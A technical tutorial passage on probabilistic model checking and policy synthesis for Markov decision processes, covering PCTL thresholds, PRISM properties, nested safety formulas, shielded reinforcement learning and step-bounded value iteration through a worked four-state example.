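|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly dangerous | ¬P<α | Pmax≥α | P∃≥α |
| Unavoidably dangerous | P≥α | Pmin≥α | P∀≥α |
| Safe under every policy | P<α | Pmax<α | P∀<α |
| Safe under at least one policy | ¬P≥α | Pmin<α | P∃<α |

Katoen allows an interval in place of a comparison, and again the probability must lie in it under every policy. The formula P[0.03, 0.13][F≤5 bad] is true in A and bounds the risk from both sides, which no formula with a single comparison does.

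"Every policy" can also mean every policy in a smaller class, which Forejt and colleagues make a parameter of the definition. If the class contains only policies that obey a filter that forbids leaving A, P<0.05[F≤5 bad] becomes true in A. If it contains just one policy, the formulas describe danger under that policy.

One common restriction allows only fair policies. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, a path that visits a state infinitely often must also take each action available there infinitely often. This rules out a policy that never runs one of two parallel programs. The restriction can change whether an event eventually happens, but not the probability that it happens within k steps, because a policy can take any available actions for the first k steps and be fair afterwards.

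### Thresholds of 0 and 1

PCTL can also express some of the properties that CTL expresses without numbers. "Some path leads to a bad state within k steps" is the same as

¬P≤0[F≤k bad],

which means that at least one policy has a risk above zero. In the running example, with k = 5, it is true in A, B and C.

A probability of 1 does not always mean certainty. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that P≥1[F φ] is weaker than the CTL requirement that every path reaches φ. Under "always wait", the one path on which the agent survives forever has probability zero, so it violates the CTL requirement but not the PCTL one.

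With a step bound, P≥1[F≤k φ] is true only if every path reaches φ within k steps. A path that avoids φ for k steps shares its first k steps with a set of paths whose probability is a product of k positive numbers. This probability is above zero, so the probability of reaching φ within k steps would be less than 1.

### Six requirements as formulas

A requirement written in English often doesn't specify which policies it covers. "The risk is below 5%" could mean that the risk is below 5% under every policy, or that at least one policy keeps it below 5%. Whoever writes the formula has to decide which is meant first. The requirements in the next table all refer to the running example, with the alarm in C.

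| Requirement | Formula | In A |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent does, its risk of reaching a bad state within five steps is below 5%. | P<0.05[F≤5 bad] | false |
| The agent is able to keep this risk below 5%. | ¬P≥0.05[F≤5 bad] | true |
| Whatever the agent does, it stays out of bad states for five steps with probability at least 85%. | P≥0.85[G≤5 ¬bad] | true |
| The very next step leads to a bad state with probability at most 1%. | P≤0.01[X bad] | true |
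| The probability of reaching a bad state within five steps with no alarm beforehand is below 5%. | P<0.05[¬alarm U≤5 bad] | true |
| Whenever there is an alarm, the risk within the next five steps is at most 5%. | alarm → P≤0.05[F≤5 bad] | true, but false in C |

The fifth requirement uses "until" to forbid one event before another. An agent can get from A to B without passing through C only by waiting, so the worst case is to wait five times, which gives a probability of 0.0490 of doing so. If the formula did not mention the alarm, the worst-case probability would be 0.1267. The requirement limits the probability of harm without warning but not of harm after a warning. It is trivially true in C because every path from C starts with the alarm on.

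Swapping the two labels gives a different requirement. The formula ¬bad U≤5 alarm is true on a path if an alarm occurs within five steps and no bad state comes before it. An agent that never leaves A never triggers the alarm, so the minimum probability of satisfying the formula is 0.

The last requirement is true in A only because there is no alarm in A, and an implication is automatically true when its left side is false. In C there is an alarm, the risk is 0.1, and the formula is false. "Whenever" means in every state the system can reach, so the system fails this requirement even though the formula is true in its initial state.

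PCTL cannot express every requirement of this kind. For example, bounding the probability that a run contains both an alarm and a bad state, in either order, would require joining two temporal operators with "and" inside one P, which the grammar does not allow. Joining two separate P-formulas with "and" does not help, because the probabilities of two events do not determine the probability that both happen in the same run. Linear temporal logic (LTL), another language for properties of paths, allows such combinations.

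### The same properties in PRISM

PRISM is a program that checks probabilistic models. PRISM's *Property Specification*, the part of its manual about writing requirements, describes a language that includes both PCTL and LTL. The formulas look almost the same as on paper, with `!` for "not", `=>` for "implies" and labels in quotation marks. Engineers can define constants and give names to properties, and then use the names in other properties. For the running example, a file might contain:

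```
const int k = 5;
const double alpha = 0.05;

"safe": P<alpha [ F<=k "bad" ];
"unavoidable": P>=alpha [ F<=k "bad" ];
"possible": !"safe";

Pmax=? [ F<=k "bad" ];
Pmin=? [ F<=k "bad" ];
```

By default, PRISM gives the result for the initial state. In A, the first two properties are false and the third is true. The last two lines return 0.1267 and 0.0394.

According to the manual, a lower bound (> or >=) in a property applies to the minimum probability over all policies, and an upper bound (< or <=) applies to the maximum. This is because the formula must hold under every policy, and if the policy with the smallest probability satisfies a lower bound, every other policy does too.

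Because PRISM looks at the initial state, a "whenever" requirement needs extra care. If the engineer types

`"alarm" => P<=0.05 [ F<=5 "bad" ]`

the result is true, because there is no alarm in A. To check every reachable state, the engineer has to use a filter:

`filter(forall, "alarm" => P<=0.05 [ F<=5 "bad" ])`

This version is false because of C. In older versions of PRISM, the first line was enough, since the program checked all states by default. An old properties file can therefore produce a reassuring result today for a property its author didn't intend to check.

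A threshold also has a different meaning inside a `multi` query, which handles several objectives at once. On its own, `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` means that every policy has a probability below 0.01 of reaching an error. When the same expression appears inside `multi(...)` with a second objective, the query by default checks whether a single policy can meet both.

PRISM also accepts time limits that are not in the basic PCTL grammar. `F[10,20]` covers only steps 10 to 20, and `F=10` covers only step 10. If the system can leave a bad state, `F=10 "bad"` and `F<=10 "bad"` usually have different probabilities.

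### Asking for the number instead of a verdict

The forms `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?` come from PRISM and require no extra computation. To decide whether P<0.05[F≤5 bad] is true, a model checker already has to compute the largest probability, as Forejt and colleagues explain, and then compare it with 0.05.

The two numbers determine the verdict for every threshold α. With k = 5, A is unavoidably dangerous for α up to 0.0394, possibly but not unavoidably dangerous for α above 0.0394 and up to 0.1267, and not dangerous for higher α. A team can look at the numbers before agreeing on an acceptable risk, and can also see how close they are to a given threshold. Under "always wait" with a threshold of 0.05, for example, a small error in the estimated danger of waiting would reverse the result.

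A probability close to the threshold can also lead to a wrong verdict, because PRISM's numerical results are approximate, partly due to rounding. If the true probability equals the threshold, as in C for α = 0.1, a rounding error in the last digit can turn "true" into "false", and someone who sees only the verdict would not notice.

With numerical results, an engineer can also plot the risk against the time limit k by leaving k undefined in the properties file and having PRISM run through a range of values. Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest computing the largest probability of an error for every k from 0 to 100 and recommend such plots for spotting patterns.

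In the running example, the plot of the smallest probability has a kink where the safest plan changes. Up to k = 11, the safest plan is to wait until the last step and then leave, so that time runs out before the crossing. The risk of this plan rises with every wait and reaches 0.0956 at k = 11. At k = 12 it would be 0.1047, more than the 0.1 risk of leaving at once and crossing. From k = 12 on, the safest plan is to leave immediately, and the smallest probability stays at exactly 0.1. The largest probability keeps rising and is about 0.664 at k = 100. With a threshold of 0.05, the verdict on unavoidable danger changes only once, between k = 6 and k = 7, so the later change of plan cannot be seen from the verdict.

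`Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?` produce a number rather than a truth value, so they can only appear as the outermost operator of a PCTL formula. A requirement on the probability of reaching a risky state therefore still needs a threshold that defines which states are risky.

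## Formulas inside formulas, and finding a policy that satisfies them

Suppose a team wants a person to take over from a robot whenever the robot's risk of a collision within the next five steps is 5% or more, but wants these takeovers to be rare. The team then has to limit the probability of reaching a state with that much risk, as well as the probability of a collision. PCTL can express this by nesting one P inside another.

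### The inner formula as a label

In the running example, with k = 5 and α = 0.05, the requirement might be

P≥0.8[G≤20 ¬P≥0.05[F≤5 bad]],

or in words, "with probability at least 80%, the agent stays out of unavoidably dangerous states for 20 steps". A model checker works from the inside out. It first finds the states where P≥0.05[F≤5 bad] is true, which are B and C but not A, whose smallest risk is 0.0394. It then gives B and C a new label, "danger", and checks P≥0.8[G≤20 ¬danger], which no longer contains a formula inside a formula.

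An agent that always waits in A stays out of B and C for 20 steps with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. No policy does better, because leaving A leads straight to C. The formula is false in A because it has to hold under every policy, and an agent that leaves at once has probability 0 of staying out of B and C. The formula ¬P<0.8[G≤20 ¬danger] is true in A because it only requires at least one policy with a probability of 0.8 or more.

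Avoiding danger and avoiding harm can require different policies. Over 20 steps, an agent that always waits ends up in B with probability 0.182, while one that leaves at once does so with probability 0.1. Under the nested formula, arriving in C counts as a failure, even though nine in ten crossings succeed.

The result also depends on which kind of danger the inner formula describes. If "danger" means possibly dangerous, A gets the label too, because its largest risk is 0.1267, and every policy then fails before the agent takes a step.

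A team might go further and demand that the five-step risk stay below 5% in every state the agent can reach. But then k and α no longer matter. A bad state has a risk of 1, so the agent must never be able to reach one, and its risk is then 0 in every state it can reach. To make k and α matter again, the team can allow some failures, as the 80% threshold does, or exempt bad states by writing bad ∨ P<0.05[F≤5 bad].

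### One policy for the whole formula

When a model checker replaces the inner formula with a label, it checks the inner P against all policies, then checks the outer P against all policies again. A designer building an agent instead needs to find one policy whose Markov chain satisfies the whole formula, a problem called synthesis. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, warn against confusing the two problems.

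If α is lowered to 0.045, A still passes the inner test and the outer test also succeeds, but with two different agents. A passes the inner test because an agent that waits four times and then leaves has a five-step risk of 0.0394. The outer test succeeds because an agent that always waits avoids B and C for 20 steps with probability 0.818. However, the agent that always waits has a five-step risk of 0.0490 whenever it is in A, which is above α. The agent that plans to leave has a risk of 0.0394 only at the start. After one wait, its next five steps include the crossing, and its risk is 0.1267.

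No other policy succeeds either. To stay out of C for 20 steps with probability at least 0.8, an agent must be almost certain to keep waiting. Its five-step risk at the start is then at least 0.0488, even if it randomises. With α = 0.05, "always wait" satisfies both levels.

The same issue arises when a requirement joins two P-formulas with "and". In *Planning for Stochastic Games with Co-safe Objectives*, Song, Feng and Zhang describe a gambler with 10 credits and two buttons. Pressing the bold button wins 10 credits or loses 8 with equal probability. Pressing the cautious one wins 2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses 1. The gambler wants more than a 20% chance of reaching 20 credits, and at most a 30% chance that ruin remains more likely than not throughout the next n rounds. Pressing the bold button achieves the first aim, and always pressing the cautious one achieves the second,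 but the gambler needs one policy for both. Always pressing the cautious button is such a policy, because it gains a credit per round on average and so very probably leads to 20 credits as well.

### Why the policy may need memory and randomness

An agent can minimise the risk of one event within k steps without randomness, remembering only how many steps are left. Two examples by Bordais and colleagues show that this is no longer true when a requirement has to hold again at every step.

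In the first, an agent chooses between action a, which reaches a target immediately with probability 1/2, and action b, which does so with probability 1/4. If it misses, it chooses again. At every step, the probability of reaching the target within two steps must be exactly 5/8, and the probability of reaching it in one step must be at least 1/2 or at most 1/4. The first condition prevents the agent from repeating an action, and the second prevents it from choosing between them at random. Taking a twice gives 3/4 and b twice gives 7/16, but one of each gives 5/8 in either order. The agent therefore has to alternate, which requires remembering its last action.

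In the second example, the agent must always have a probability of at least 9/16 of reaching a target within two steps. For this MDP, the requirement reduces to the probability of choosing a now, multiplied by the probability of choosing b next, being at least 1/4. A deterministic agent can only meet this condition by choosing a and then b. But when it is about to choose b, its probability of choosing a is 0, so the condition fails. An agent that chooses between a and b with equal probability at every step always meets the condition, because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

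### How hard synthesis is

Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006) that no algorithm can solve the synthesis problem for every PCTL formula if policies may use the whole history. This holds even for a small part of the logic, with unbounded operators and only the thresholds "exactly 5/8", "exactly 1" and "above 0".

Synthesis becomes easier if the designer restricts the policies or the formulas. The table follows the overview by Bordais and colleagues, whose logic extends PCTL with comparisons between probabilities, such as "this event is twice as likely as that one". The entries for time and memory are upper bounds.

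| Policies | All operators have step bounds | A step-bounded formula must hold in every reachable state | Any formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Memoryless, randomised | polynomial memory | polynomial memory | exponential time |
| History-dependent, deterministic | polynomial memory | doubly exponential time | undecidable |
| History-dependent, randomised | exponential memory | undecidable | undecidable |

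"NP-complete" means that a proposed policy is easy to verify, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general. Policies whose memory size the designer fixes in advance fall between the memoryless and history-dependent rows. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2017) gives an algorithm for this case that always terminates and finds a policy whenever one exists. The algorithm handles PCTL\*, a larger logic that also allows combinations of temporal operators inside a single P.

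If every operator has a step bound, an algorithm only has to look a limited number of steps ahead. For the requirement with 20 outer and five inner steps, the limit is at most 25. The algorithm can treat the probability of each action after each path shorter than this limit as an unknown, translate the formula into polynomial inequalities, and test whether they have a solution.

The third column of the table needs another method, because the agent never stops. For each state, the algorithm of Bordais and colleagues starts with all short plans that satisfy the formula there. It then repeatedly deletes every plan that no remaining plan in the next state can continue, until there are none left to delete. This process always ends for deterministic plans, because there are only finitely many of them. With randomised plans it can go on forever. In the coin-tossing example, the upper limit on one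 of the probabilities keeps falling towards 1/2 without reaching it.

For randomised policies, Bordais and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve this case. Their proof encodes the counters of a simple computer in the policy's probabilities, which requires conditions such as "this probability is six times that one". PCTL cannot express these conditions, so the proof does not settle the question for formulas with plain thresholds.

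Song and colleagues identify another solvable class, co-safe PCTL. If a formula in this class is true, a finite number of steps is enough to show it. For example, a formula can require that, with probability above 99%, a robot that runs out of battery during its lifetime of m steps is fully charged again within n steps. Synthesis is decidable for this class, including with randomised, history-dependent policies, but even the algorithm for deterministic policies can take triply exponential time.

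### Safe PCTL and Continuing PCTL

Many safety requirements are the reverse of co-safe. A finite number of steps can show that an agent has violated "never reach a bad state", but can't show that it will always comply. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, study such formulas under the name of safe PCTL:

```
Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | Φ ∨ Φ | P≥q[φ]
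φ ::= X Φ | Φ W Φ
```

W is the "weak until" operator. Φ₁ W Φ₂ is true on a path if Φ₁ holds until Φ₂ does, or if Φ₁ holds forever. "Always Φ" is therefore equivalent to Φ W false.

According to Ohlmann and colleagues, it is an open question whether synthesis for safe PCTL is decidable. They also list decidability as unknown for full PCTL with randomised, history-dependent policies, but this seems to be a mistake, since they call that problem undecidable in their introduction and cite the 2006 result. In the 2026 conference version, they add that synthesis for safe PCTL is NP-hard even with memoryless, randomised policies.

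Their algorithm works for a smaller logic, Continuing PCTL (CPCTL), which has no "or" and no "next":

```
Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥q[φ]
φ ::= Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)
```

Φ₁ now has to be true up to and including the moment when Φ₂ becomes true. The logic still allows nesting, and Ohlmann and colleagues prove that some of its nested formulas have no unnested equivalent.

One of the paper's examples shows why a designer cannot just choose the policy with the least risk. The formula is P≥7/12[G P≥7/12[G ¬a]], where a marks the bad states. The safest policy avoids them with probability 3/4, but half the time it passes through a state from which the chance of avoiding them is only 1/2. That state violates the inner condition, which therefore holds throughout with probability only 1/2, less than the 7/12 the outer condition requires. A second policy takes a single gamble that succeeds with probability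 2/3. It is riskier overall but satisfies the formula, because its chance of avoiding the bad states is at least 2/3 until the gamble.

### From one global formula to local conditions

To find a policy, Ohlmann and colleagues build an augmented MDP, in which each state also includes assumptions about the future. Each state formula inside the requirement has a bit, which is 1 if the policy is supposed to make the formula true. Each path formula has a number, which is an assumed lower bound on its probability. When the agent picks an action, it also picks the bits and numbers for each possible next state.

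Two conditions keep these assumptions honest. State compatibility concerns the bits in one state. For instance, the bit for P≥0.6[G ¬bad] may be 1 only if the number for G ¬bad is at least 0.6. Path compatibility links each number to those that follow. As long as the first condition of a "weak until" holds and the second does not, the number ν(s) must satisfy

ν(s) ≤ the sum over all actions a and next states s′ of δ(a) · P(s, a, s′) · ν(s′),

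where δ(a) is the probability that the agent picks a. If both conditions hold, the number can be as high as 1, and if the first fails, it must be 0.

In the running example, the number for G ¬bad can be 1 in the safe exit G and must be 0 in B, so in C it can be at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. It can therefore also be up to 0.9 in A if the agent leaves. If the agent waits, the number has to grow, because the agent moves to B with probability 0.01, and the number there is 0. Starting from 0.6, it must be at least 0.6/0.99 ≈ 0.606 after one wait and about 0.897 after 40. After 41 waits it would have to exceed 0.9, which no policy can achieve, so the agent can wait at most 40 times before it has to leave.

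By the coherence theorem, if a policy meets both conditions in every augmented state it can reach, all the bits and numbers are correct, so a designer can verify the whole nested formula by checking one step at a time. The theorem covers all of safe PCTL.

### The value-iteration algorithm

For Continuing PCTL, the algorithm CPCTL-VI searches for suitable assumptions. It keeps a set of achievable combinations of bits and numbers for each state. Each number starts at 1 if some policy can satisfy the underlying conditions on labels forever with certainty, and at 0 otherwise. In each round, the algorithm computes new combinations from those in the next states. It stops when the initial state has a combination that meets all the thresholds.

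Suppose the requirement is P≥0.9[G P≥0.6[G ¬bad]]. Initially, both numbers are 1 in state G and 0 in the other three states. The first round raises them to 0.9 in C, and the second raises them to 0.9 in A through the action of leaving. The algorithm then stops with the policy "leave at once".

Ohlmann and colleagues prove that every combination CPCTL-VI produces is achievable and yields a policy whose memory consists of the current bits and numbers. They also prove that the algorithm succeeds after finitely many rounds if some policy satisfies the formula with every threshold slightly higher. But the algorithm cannot prove that no policy satisfies a formula, and it has no rule for stopping when none does. If the inner threshold in the example were 0.95, no policy would qualify, since C offers only 0.9, and the loop would run forever.

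Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on two grids in which a robot must reach a goal on slippery ground. The aim was to maximise the probability of always staying in states with at least a 60% chance of avoiding the unsafe edges on the way to the goal. On the first grid, a wall separates two corridors, and the best policy takes the right-hand one. This corridor has a higher average risk of reaching an edge than the left one but is less likely to lead to a high-risk state.

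### Learning under a nested requirement

In 2026, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli extended their method to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The algorithm in *SC2* is a shield that restricts the probabilities the agent may give its actions, instead of forbidding individual actions. A neural network proposes a probability for each action, together with numbers for the next states. If the proposal violates the local conditions, the algorithm blends it with one known to satisfy them, until the result satisfies them too.

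Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training, and that the best policy the shield allows is also the best among all policies that satisfy the formula. The first guarantee requires the algorithm to be given the MDP's correct transition probabilities. The second doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the best allowed policy.

The experiments use the formula P≥q[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]] with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest reading the inner part as a condition for human takeover: a person might step in when the chance of staying safe for ever falls below 60%. There are four environments:

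- a media-streaming buffer with room for 20 packets, where the agent chooses between fast and slow transmission and becomes unsafe if it chooses "fast" in more than half of the steps
- a 15 × 15 grid with bombs and unreliable movement
- a small Pacman game on an 8 × 10 grid with one ghost
- a larger Pacman game on a 15 × 19 grid, with more than 100,000 states even after the researchers left the coins out of the safety model

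The plots show the rewards for both values of q, averaged over three training runs, or five for Pacman. The experiments include no comparison with another method, so they show that the approach is feasible at this size but not how much reward it loses compared with a simpler shield.

### Where step bounds fit

Continuing PCTL has no step-bounded operators, so P<0.05[F≤5 bad] is not one of its formulas. Ohlmann and colleagues' grammar for safe PCTL also leaves them out, but Song and colleagues use an earlier definition of safe PCTL that includes them.

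A designer can still express a bound on the outermost operator by adding a step counter to the state. If the label "step20" marks the states where the counter has reached 20, then the Continuing PCTL formula Φ W (Φ ∧ step20) means that Φ holds for 20 steps.

An inner bound is harder because its five-step count restarts in every state. A clock that repeatedly runs from 0 to 5 solves part of the problem. If it shows 2 now, it will next show 1 in exactly five steps, so "no bad state within five steps" becomes ¬bad W (¬bad ∧ clock1). The full formula joins six such cases with "or", one for each clock reading. Safe PCTL allows this, so a designer can use the coherence theorem to verify a proposed policy. Continuing PCTL has no "or", so neither CPCTL-VI nor the learning algorithm accepts the translated formula. The algorithm of Bordais and colleagues accepts inner bounds directly, but it searches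 only deterministic policies and requires the inner formula to hold in every reachable state.

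## Computing the probability by counting down the steps

The risks in A have so far come from listing every plan and calculating the risk of each. This is easy in the running example because the agent's only decision is when to leave. In a model with ten states and two actions in each, an agent with 20 steps has 2²⁰⁰ deterministic step-counting policies. Model checkers avoid listing them by working backwards from the risk in every state when no steps are left. They use those risks to find the risk with one step left, and continue until they reach k steps.

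### The recursion

Let i be the number of steps left. The largest risk satisfies three rules:

- pmax(s, i) = 1 if s is bad.
- pmax(s, 0) = 0 if s is not bad.
- If s is not bad and i is at least 1, then pmax(s, i) = the maximum, over all actions a available in s, of the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) · pmax(s′, i − 1).

The rules for the smallest risk, pmin, are the same, except that the last one takes the minimum instead of the maximum. If the agent follows a fixed memoryless policy, the last rule averages over the policy's choice of action instead of taking a maximum or minimum.

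In the running example, with no steps left, B has the value 1 and the other states have 0. With one step left, C has the value 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. In A, waiting gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and leaving gives 0, because the agent is then in C with no steps left to cross. So pmax(A, 1) is 0.01 and pmin(A, 1) is 0. With two steps left, leaving A gives 0.1, the value of C with one step left.

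The recursion gives bad states the value 1 whatever happens afterwards, so it works even if the modeller has not made them absorbing. Forejt and colleagues state it for the more general path formula φ₁ U≤k φ₂, which also requires giving the value 0 to any state where both φ₁ and φ₂ are false. For "a bad state within five steps with no alarm beforehand", this rule sets the value of C to 0, so only the risk of waiting remains.

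### Why it gives the right answer

The proof is by induction on i. With no steps left, the event has already happened if s is bad and can't happen otherwise, so the values 1 and 0 are correct for every policy.

Now suppose that the values for i − 1 steps are correct, and take a state s that is not bad. Any policy σ starts by choosing each action a with some probability δ(a). After the agent has moved to s′, the rest of σ is a policy for the remaining i − 1 steps. It may use the fact that the agent came from s through a, but by assumption its risk is still at most pmax(s′, i − 1). Therefore

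pσ(s, i) ≤ the sum over all a of δ(a) · [the sum over all s′ of P(s, a, s′) · pmax(s′, i − 1)].

The right-hand side is an average of the values of the actions, so it is at most the largest of them. Therefore no policy, even one with memory and randomness, can exceed the value in the recursion. An agent can reach this value by taking the action with the largest value and then following a policy that is optimal for i − 1 steps. The proof for the minimum is the same with the inequalities reversed.

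### The values for state A

The table gives the smallest and largest risks in A for up to 12 steps, together with the action that produces each of them.

| Steps left | Smallest risk | Safest action | Largest risk | Riskiest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | leave | 0.01 | wait |
| 2 | 0.01 | wait | 0.1 | leave |
| 3 | 0.0199 | wait | 0.109 | wait |
| 4 | 0.0297 | wait | 0.1179 | wait |
| 5 | 0.0394 | wait | 0.1267 | wait |
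| 6 | 0.0490 | wait | 0.1355 | wait |
| 7 | 0.0585 | wait | 0.1441 | wait |
| 8 | 0.0679 | wait | 0.1527 | wait |
| 9 | 0.0773 | wait | 0.1611 | wait |
| 10 | 0.0865 | wait | 0.1695 | wait |
| 11 | 0.0956 | wait | 0.1778 | wait |
| 12 | 0.1 | leave | 0.1861 | wait |

For k ≥ 2, the largest risk is 1 − 0.9 · 0.99ᵏ⁻², because the riskiest plan is to wait k − 2 times, then leave and cross in the last two steps. The smallest risk is 1 − 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ up to k = 11. From k = 12 on, the safest plan is to leave at once, so the smallest risk stays at 0.1.

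Each of the two columns of actions is a complete policy. An agent with a limit of five steps starts in the row for five and moves up one row after each step. The resulting plans match the safest and riskiest of the six listed earlier. In the notation of Forejt and colleagues, an agent that has taken j of its k steps looks up the action for its current state with k − j steps left.

### Why the best policy has to count

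The safest action in A changes from leaving to waiting and back to leaving as the number of steps left changes. A memoryless policy cannot take the number of steps left into account, so no memoryless policy, even a randomised one, matches the 0.0394 in the row for five steps.

Forejt and colleagues describe a similar case with rewards instead of risks. An agent can stay in a state with reward 1, or move to a state with reward 2 and from there to one with reward 0. To be in the best state after exactly three steps, it has to stay twice and then move. A memoryless agent can't time its move this way because it chooses based only on its current state.

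If there is a budget instead of a step limit, the agent has to keep track of what it has spent. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an example with a budget of 5. The first stage costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. In the second stage, the agent can choose an action that always costs 3, or a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the first stage cost 1, the agent should choose the fixed cost, which brings the total to 4. If it cost 3, the fixed cost would exceed the budget, so the agent should gamble. This policy stays within the budget with probability 3/4, while always choosing the same action does so with probability 1/2.

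### From a threshold to a number of steps

An engineer can also fix α and look in the table for the first k at which A becomes dangerous.

| α | A is possibly dangerous from | A is unavoidably dangerous from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| 0.05 | k = 2 | k = 7 |
| 0.1 | k = 2 | k = 12 |
| 0.15 | k = 8 | never |

One number per cell is enough because the risk never falls when k increases. With α = 0.05, an agent that chooses well can keep its risk below the threshold for any limit up to six steps. With α = 0.15, it can do so for any limit, since the smallest risk never exceeds 0.1.

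Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, call such a question a quantile query. They began studying these queries after colleagues who work on operating systems told them that this was the more natural way to pose the question. For example, they ask how long a program competing for a shared resource must be prepared to wait to have a probability above 0.9 of getting it in that time. Each state can have its own cost, and a limit on steps is the case where every cost is 1. The two columns above correspond to two kinds of query. An existential query requires some policy to reach the threshold, and a universal query requires every policy to do so.

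The obvious algorithm computes the risk for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches α. For unavoidable danger with α = 0.15, however, this search would never end. Ummels and Baier therefore first compute the probability without any limit. If the threshold is higher, the answer is "never". If it is lower, the answer is at most

h · n · c · mⁿ,

where n is the number of states, c is the largest cost, and m is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities. The factor h depends on the gap between the threshold and the unlimited probability. It is the negative logarithm of this gap, rounded up, and at least 1.

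For unavoidable danger in A with α = 0.05, the gap is 0.1 − 0.05, so h = 3. There are four states, each step costs 1, and the largest denominator is 100. The formula guarantees an answer within 3 × 4 × 1 × 100⁴ = 1.2 billion steps, but the search finds it at k = 7. The bound is useful in theory because it proves that the search ends in at most exponential time.

If the threshold equals the unlimited probability, existential queries have a much smaller bound, n · c, which would be four steps in the running example. Ummels and Baier show that this bound can fail for universal queries with "at least α", and they leave open how to bound the answer. It also fails in the running example, where A becomes unavoidably dangerous only at k = 12 if α = 0.1.

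Thresholds of 0 and 1 are much easier. The smallest k for which some policy has any risk is the length of the shortest path to a bad state. For the other cases with these thresholds, Ummels and Baier give a polynomial-time algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

### A protocol check from 1994

The same recursion also computes the probability of something good happening by a deadline. Hansson and Jonsson's 1994 paper on their logic includes the example of a protocol that resends lost messages. The channel loses 10% of them, and the requirement is that a message arrives within five steps with probability at least 99%:

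sent → P≥0.99[F≤5 received].

A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, which is exactly the required value. So the answer depends on whether a second attempt fits into the five steps.

Suppose an attempt takes one step and the sender needs another step to notice a loss. The states that matter are then "sending", "lost" and "received". In each round, the value of "sending" is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the previous value of "lost", and the value of "lost" is the previous value of "sending".

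| Steps left | Sending | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

This timing leaves room for a third attempt, so the protocol meets the requirement with a probability of 0.999. If the sender took three steps to notice a loss, the second attempt would end exactly at the deadline and the probability would be 0.99. The protocol would still pass, but only because the required probability is "at least" 0.99 rather than "more than" 0.99.

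### What the calculation costs

Each round of the recursion is one pass through every transition in the model, so a limit of k steps takes k passes. Forejt and colleagues timed the same kind of pass on a standard test model of the FireWire protocol with 530,965 states. On a 2.53 GHz processor, 621 passes took 5.74 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds each.

The program only has to keep two values per state, one from the current round and one from the previous round. But if the user wants the policy as well as the probability, the program also has to store an action for each combination of state and steps left.

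Gauss–Seidel iteration, which overwrites each value as soon as a new one is available, can save more memory and time, but it can give wrong results when the formula has a step limit. This is because the new values already count the current step. If the first pass updates C before A, it sets C to 0.1 and then computes a risk of 0.1 for leaving A. This is the risk within two steps, but the first pass should cover only one. Forejt and colleagues found Gauss–Seidel iteration faster than ordinary passes in all of their tests, none of which had a step limit in the formula.

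For a Markov chain, a shortcut when k is very large is to make the bad states absorbing and write the transition probabilities as a matrix M, with a row and a column for each state. The entries of Mᵏ are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in k steps. Squaring M three times gives M², M⁴ and M⁸. Under "always wait", the probability of moving from A to B is 0.01 in M, 0.0199 in M², 0.0394 in M⁴ and 0.0773 in M⁸. A limit of a million steps takes 19 squarings and six further multiplications.

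But each matrix multiplication can take a lot of computation. A state usually leads directly to only a few others, so most entries of M are zero, and a pass can skip those entries. Squaring M makes many of them nonzero. With n states, multiplying two full matrices the usual way takes about n³ multiplications of numbers, or more than 10¹⁷ for the FireWire model. So the shortcut suits small chains with a very large step limit.

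### Why the shortcut fails when there is a choice

Squaring works because every step uses the same matrix. In an MDP, the best action can change from one step to the next, and each way of choosing actions has its own matrix. The running example has one matrix for waiting in A and one for leaving. Over k steps, these two matrices form 2ᵏ possible sequences, and the best sequence depends on k.

Doubling the best plan instead of the matrix can give a plan that is riskier than necessary. The safest plan for two steps is to wait once and then leave, with a risk of 0.01. If the agent uses this plan twice in a row, it is in C after the first two steps and has to cross. The total risk is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, whereas the safest four-step plan has a risk of 0.0297.

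This does not rule out a faster method, and for three decades nobody knew whether one existed. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied how to find an optimal policy for a limited number of steps. They observed that the method of k passes takes exponential time if k is given in binary. Each additional binary digit doubles the number of passes, and a million has only 20 digits.

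Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) settled the question in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* by proving that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a given action is the best first step for reaching a target within k steps, when k is written in binary. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time. Unlike many results of this kind, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

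The proof turns a computer program into an MDP, with each variable as a state. If an instruction sets x to the larger of x + y and y + y, state x has two actions, one that leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each and one that always leads to y. After n rounds, a variable's value is 2ⁿ times the largest probability of being in the target after exactly n steps. Finding the best action then means comparing two variables at the end of a long run. Balaji and colleagues show that such programs can simulate any computation that takes exponential time, and that the proof works for "within n steps" as well as "after exactly n steps".

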